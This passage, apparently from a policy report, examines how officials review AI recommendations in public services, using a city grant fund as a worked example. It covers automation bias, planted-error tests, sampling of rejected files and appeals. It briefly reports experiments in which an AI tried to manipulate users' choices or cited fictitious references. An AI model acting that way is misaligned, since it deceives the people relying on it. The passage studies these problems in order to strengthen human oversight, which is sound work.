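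Most of the experiments tested volunteers, often online workers paid a little per task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on work like their own, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. Officials may therefore follow machines less readily than volunteers, and measures that helped volunteers may help officials less.

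### Judging before the recommendation appears

An officer who has already seen the AI's recommendation to refuse may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. To prevent this, the software can hide the recommendation, score, rank and draft letter until she has entered a provisional decision. It then shows her the recommendation, lets her change her decision, and records both the provisional and final decisions.

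*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of this kind of measure. In it, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation, while others had to do something first, such as choose for themselves or wait.

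When the AI was wrong, the extra step cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. People who took the extra step found the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for people with no AI. Across all the meals, the extra step did not change accuracy. One likely reason is that such steps also make people follow correct advice less often, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

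*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test, closer to office work, in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and in one of the three cases its rating contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

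The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating too, and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them now gave the right answer, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the benefit also disappeared once people saw the wrong advice.

Few participants simply followed the AI. In the first experiment, 17% ended up with the AI's wrong rating and 39% with the right one, so the remaining 45% or so must have fallen back on "medium". An override rate would have counted all of those "medium" ratings as independent judgement.

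A first judgement therefore protects Mr Hale only if it still counts after the officer has seen the score. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should settle disagreements between the official and the AI. If the officer's first decision differed from the tool's in 20 of the 100 files, and a colleague spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take almost seven hours.

Judging first has drawbacks too. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI advice on triage more when it matched their own judgement. An officer could therefore become too sure of a hasty first guess if the tool happens to share it. Buçinca's participants also disliked such steps, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, and one researcher it quotes expects users to abandon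 demanding systems in routine work. An officer can't abandon a compulsory step, but she can complete it without thinking, for example by typing "refuse" in every case.

### Seeing the file as well as the score

The five-line summary left out the four steps at Mr Hale's door. The simplest remedy is to show the doctor's letter beside the summary, in the same window, and link each claim in the summary to the page it came from. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a 2025 report on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff see the raw data people submitted as well as the system's interpretation of it.

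The evidence for this is indirect. Allegheny's screeners, who could open the original records, often noticed danger that a faulty score had missed. Small amounts of effort also seem to matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

At 20 minutes a file, reading the 100 forwarded files would take 33 hours, and the officer has 15. She could fully read the files of the 40 households ranked from 61st to 100th, where a mistake is most likely to change who gets a grant. That would take a little over 13 hours and leave less than two minutes for each of the top 60, so she would probably miss a household there that needed help less than its score implied. Following links takes less time, but they lead only to facts that the model put in the summary.

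### Reasons for agreeing as well as for departing

Many offices ask for an explanation only when an official departs from the tool. In Catalonia, according to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes a prisoner's risk rating from RisCanvi needs a second person to validate the change. The rule sounds cautious, but it pushes decisions towards the tool in several ways:

- Departing takes longer than agreeing. If written reasons take ten minutes, an officer who departs 20 times loses more than three hours.
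- Only departures leave behind a text that somebody can later use against the person who wrote it.
- Nobody can tell careful agreement from a reflex, because neither produces any record.

If the city asked for two minutes of reasons on all 100 files, the total would still be 200 minutes, and agreeing would no longer be faster than disagreeing. One-sided rules make sense when they are designed to protect the person being judged, as New York's parole rule is.

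Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested requiring people to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting AI suggestions. Students at an American university wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and a language model then gave each of them eight suggestions. The researchers had made four of the suggestions bad, for instance by having the model cite a made-up theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to justify every choice in writing. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% for the others, and accepted good suggestions about as often (86% against 81%).

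That is the best result for any measure of this kind, because it reduced bad agreement without reducing good agreement. But it comes from 129 students in one class, and many of their written reasons were superficial.

Other forms of compulsory writing have done worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings for people chatting with an AI that tried to manipulate their choices. People went along with the AI 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time with a well-timed one. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not reliably different from either of the other rates. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which measures meant to force people to think did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice.

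These results may differ because Tao's students had to explain the decision itself, whereas the people in *AI Watchdog* had to respond to an interruption. This is a guess, and making a text box compulsory does not guarantee that it will work. A language model can also fill it in. The city could make the reasons harder to fake by asking the officer to name one fact in the file that counts against her decision, with its page number, which an auditor could check in seconds. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would require officials to give reasons of their own only for the highest-stakes decisions, which would limit the extra work.

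### Time, training and protection

These procedures don't help an officer who has only nine minutes per file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether time pressure biases people towards a machine's advice, while *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a study in which people stuck more closely to the AI's suggestion when time was short. The city needn't wait for researchers to settle this, because an officer can't weigh a letter she has no time to read. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, two days are enough for only 45 files. The other 55 need more staff or a later deadline.

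Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they can't review cases promptly. That could work for a benefit that everyone who qualifies receives, but it can't for a fund limited to 80 grants, where every extra grant takes money from another household.

General training in how to think has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals who learned about common errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, but that similar training did not help medical students. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, some of the 293 participants were told to try to disprove their own view of a police investigation, and they judged an innocent suspect no more accurately than the others.

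Information about the particular tool is probably more useful. Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rated high risk reoffended, and that officials don't see this figure when they use the system. An official who knew it would surely read "high risk" differently. Participants in the 2019 experiment, where advice changed only 7% of predictions, knew that the program was right 68% of the time, and the researchers thought this had probably made them less inclined to defer.

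Protection means that managers don't punish a departure because it turned out badly. An officer who cites a fact from the file shouldn't be punished even if the household she favoured turns out to need the ramp less than another. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that agencies shouldn't reward speed. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors show why protection matters, but it also covers bad departures, such as those in the mid-Atlantic bail study. So managers should judge officials on how well they tell good advice from bad over many files, and they need a way to measure this.

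### Planting wrong recommendations

Airports measure screeners' vigilance directly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener stops them. A city could test its officials by attaching wrong recommendations to old applications that a panel has re-read and agreed how to decide. Staff should know that planted files exist, but not which ones, and the planted files must not use up any of the 80 grants.

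One city's fund is too small for this, so suppose that five cities use the same tool and each plants ten wrong recommendations. If officials catch ten of the 50, their vigilance is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. At that rate, if the tool gets 15 of every 100 real recommendations wrong, officials will miss about 12 of those mistakes.

The override rate wouldn't reveal this. Suppose that two officers, Ann and Ben, both catch 20% of wrong recommendations. Ann seldom reverses a right one, while Ben reverses right and wrong ones equally often:

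| In 100 real files, 15 with wrong recommendations | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 20% | 20% |
| Share of right recommendations reversed | 2% | 20% |
| Override rate | about 5% | 20% |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | about 14 | 29 |

An officer who signed everything would make 15 mistakes, so Ann does slightly better than that and Ben does much worse. Any measure of catching errors must therefore also record whether people leave correct output alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues about tests of AI use. So the cities need to plant some correct recommendations as well.

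*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes monitoring how often officials override AI recommendations. If an official never overrides them, or seems to do so at random, it would treat that as evidence that oversight isn't meaningful. This would identify Ben only if someone had already worked out which of his overrides were wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest a better use of override rates, which is for managers to investigate sudden drops.

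The result also depends on which errors the cities plant. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts detected 29% of them when the rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A department could therefore get a flattering figure by planting only absurd mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted two kinds of flaw in AI-assisted work, some that a reader could see in the text and others that a reader could find only by checking a claim against its evidence. The error in Mr Hale's summary was of the second kind, and a good test would include many like it.

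### Reading some of the rejected files

Even perfectly vigilant reviewers would not help the 900 households below the threshold. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

The remedy is to have somebody who doesn't know the scores read a random sample of the rejected files. Suppose she reads 60 of the 900 and decides that six, or 10%, deserved the officer's attention. That implies the tool wrongly kept about 90 households from the officer. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to about 180. To halve its width, the city would need to have roughly four times as many files read, or 240. At 20 minutes each, the work would rise from 20 hours to 80.

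The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the city would gain more from fixing the filter than from training the officer. Officials who catch 20% of errors miss about 12 in the forwarded files, while the filter probably hides several times as many households that deserved a look. The city could also use the six files to decide how to fix the filter. If they all scored between 60 and 69, the city could lower the threshold. If some scored 15, the score is missing something, and lowering the threshold a little won't help.

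Even if none of the 60 sampled households had deserved attention, there could still be as many as 45 among the 900 that did.

Cities that dislike sampling could forbid automatic rejection. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a tool for allocating humanitarian aid, says the system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Under that rule, a person at the home adaptations fund would have to read 900 more files, which would take 18 working days even at nine minutes each. A queue can also reject people in effect, because the money may run out long before the officer reaches the 800th household.

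Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that audits and reviews come too late because the designers have already fixed the priorities. This is true of audits that only correct individual files. Reviewing a sample of rejected files tests the design itself, but the objection still applies unless the results go to someone who can change the threshold.

### Recording what the official saw

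When grantees sued the National Endowment for the Humanities, the government's first set of documents did not contain the AI prompt that produced the reasons for ending their grants. An office can avoid this by saving, for each case, the tool's output, the prompt or settings, the model version, the documents the model received and the official's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for such a chain, which runs from the source data through the recommendation to the decision and its effects.

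The version matters because tools change. If a supplier retrains a model every three months, as with the Canadian visa tool, nobody can reproduce a March score in June without the old model. The output matters too, because a language model can write a different summary each time it gets the same prompt.

*Beyond accuracy* also recommends that public bodies record who justifies the assessment of a tool, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. With such a record, Mr Hale's city could name the manager who should have reacted to the 90 missing households.

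Storage is cheap, but the record holds health data, and managers can use it to rank staff by speed if it also shows which attachments the officer opened. The city could allow access to the record only for appeals and audits. The case for keeping records draws more on lawsuits than on experiments, but it is strong, because an appeal or an audit can't examine a recommendation that nobody kept.

### Notice, and an appeal to somebody who hasn't seen the score

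Mr Hale's letter told him that other households had greater need. A useful notice would add that software had scored his application, list the facts it counted, and explain how to send in anything it missed. American law already entitles most people who lose a benefit to a notice with reasons and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban found that agencies using algorithms often fall short of this. The notices tend to be vague, and hearing officers often defer to the tool or find that it has replaced every other criterion they could apply.

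The experiments by Agudo and colleagues support hiding the AI's score from the person who hears an appeal, because people judged the case with a misleading AI rating better before they saw the rating. But hiding the score also removes the tool's help when it is right. In the first experiment, people who had already seen correct advice did better than those who hadn't, though this difference disappeared in the larger second experiment.

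The appeal officer will still know that the city refused Mr Hale, and she may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Appeals also help only the people who make them, so the city should look for patterns in the successful ones. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that front-line staff shouldn't have to correct each case when someone with more authority could correct the tool.

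The home adaptations fund could carry out all these procedures, but they would take substantial staff time. Suppose a file takes 20 minutes to read. The officer would read all 100 forwarded files and ten planted ones, and spend two minutes writing reasons for each real decision. Colleagues would settle 20 disagreements, read 60 rejected files and hear 50 appeals. The total would be about 11 working days, compared with two at present and more than 44 for reading every application.

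### What governments require

Few governments require more than part of this list:

| Rule | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Notice, explanations, ways to challenge a decision, records of decisions, and staff training at the higher impact levels. A person must make the final decision at the two highest levels |
| New York's LOADinG Act, as signed in December 2024 | Review by trained people with authority to change the outcome, and regular impact assessments |
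| Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of agency decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| White House memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal |

None of the four requires officials to judge a case before they see the recommendation, to give reasons for agreeing with it, or to be tested with planted errors. None requires anyone to read a random sample of the files a tool filtered out.

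Canada's directive comes closest to requiring officials to give reasons whether they follow the tool or depart from it. Officials must be able to explain a refusal even when they agree with the tool, though the explanation could be the tool's own. The directive's weak point is that it doesn't require a person to make the final decision at impact level 2, where the immigration department put its visa tool.

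New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act originally had the most detailed description of a reviewer. Amendments in early 2025 shifted its emphasis to a public inventory of state agencies' tools and to protecting state employees' jobs. An inventory helps people learn that a tool exists, but it doesn't give the reviewer more time.

Colorado's law covers only facial recognition, and a match is easier to check than a score of someone's need, because an official can compare two photographs. The White House memorandum covers many more uses but lets agencies decide which of their tools fall under the stricter rules.

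All four rules focus more on who must be involved than on testing whether that person notices mistakes. A legislature could close much of that gap by requiring agencies to publish two figures for each tool: the share of planted errors that officials catch, and the estimated number of people the tool wrongly kept from those officials. An agency with a tool like the city's would have to report 20% and 90 people, with margins of error.
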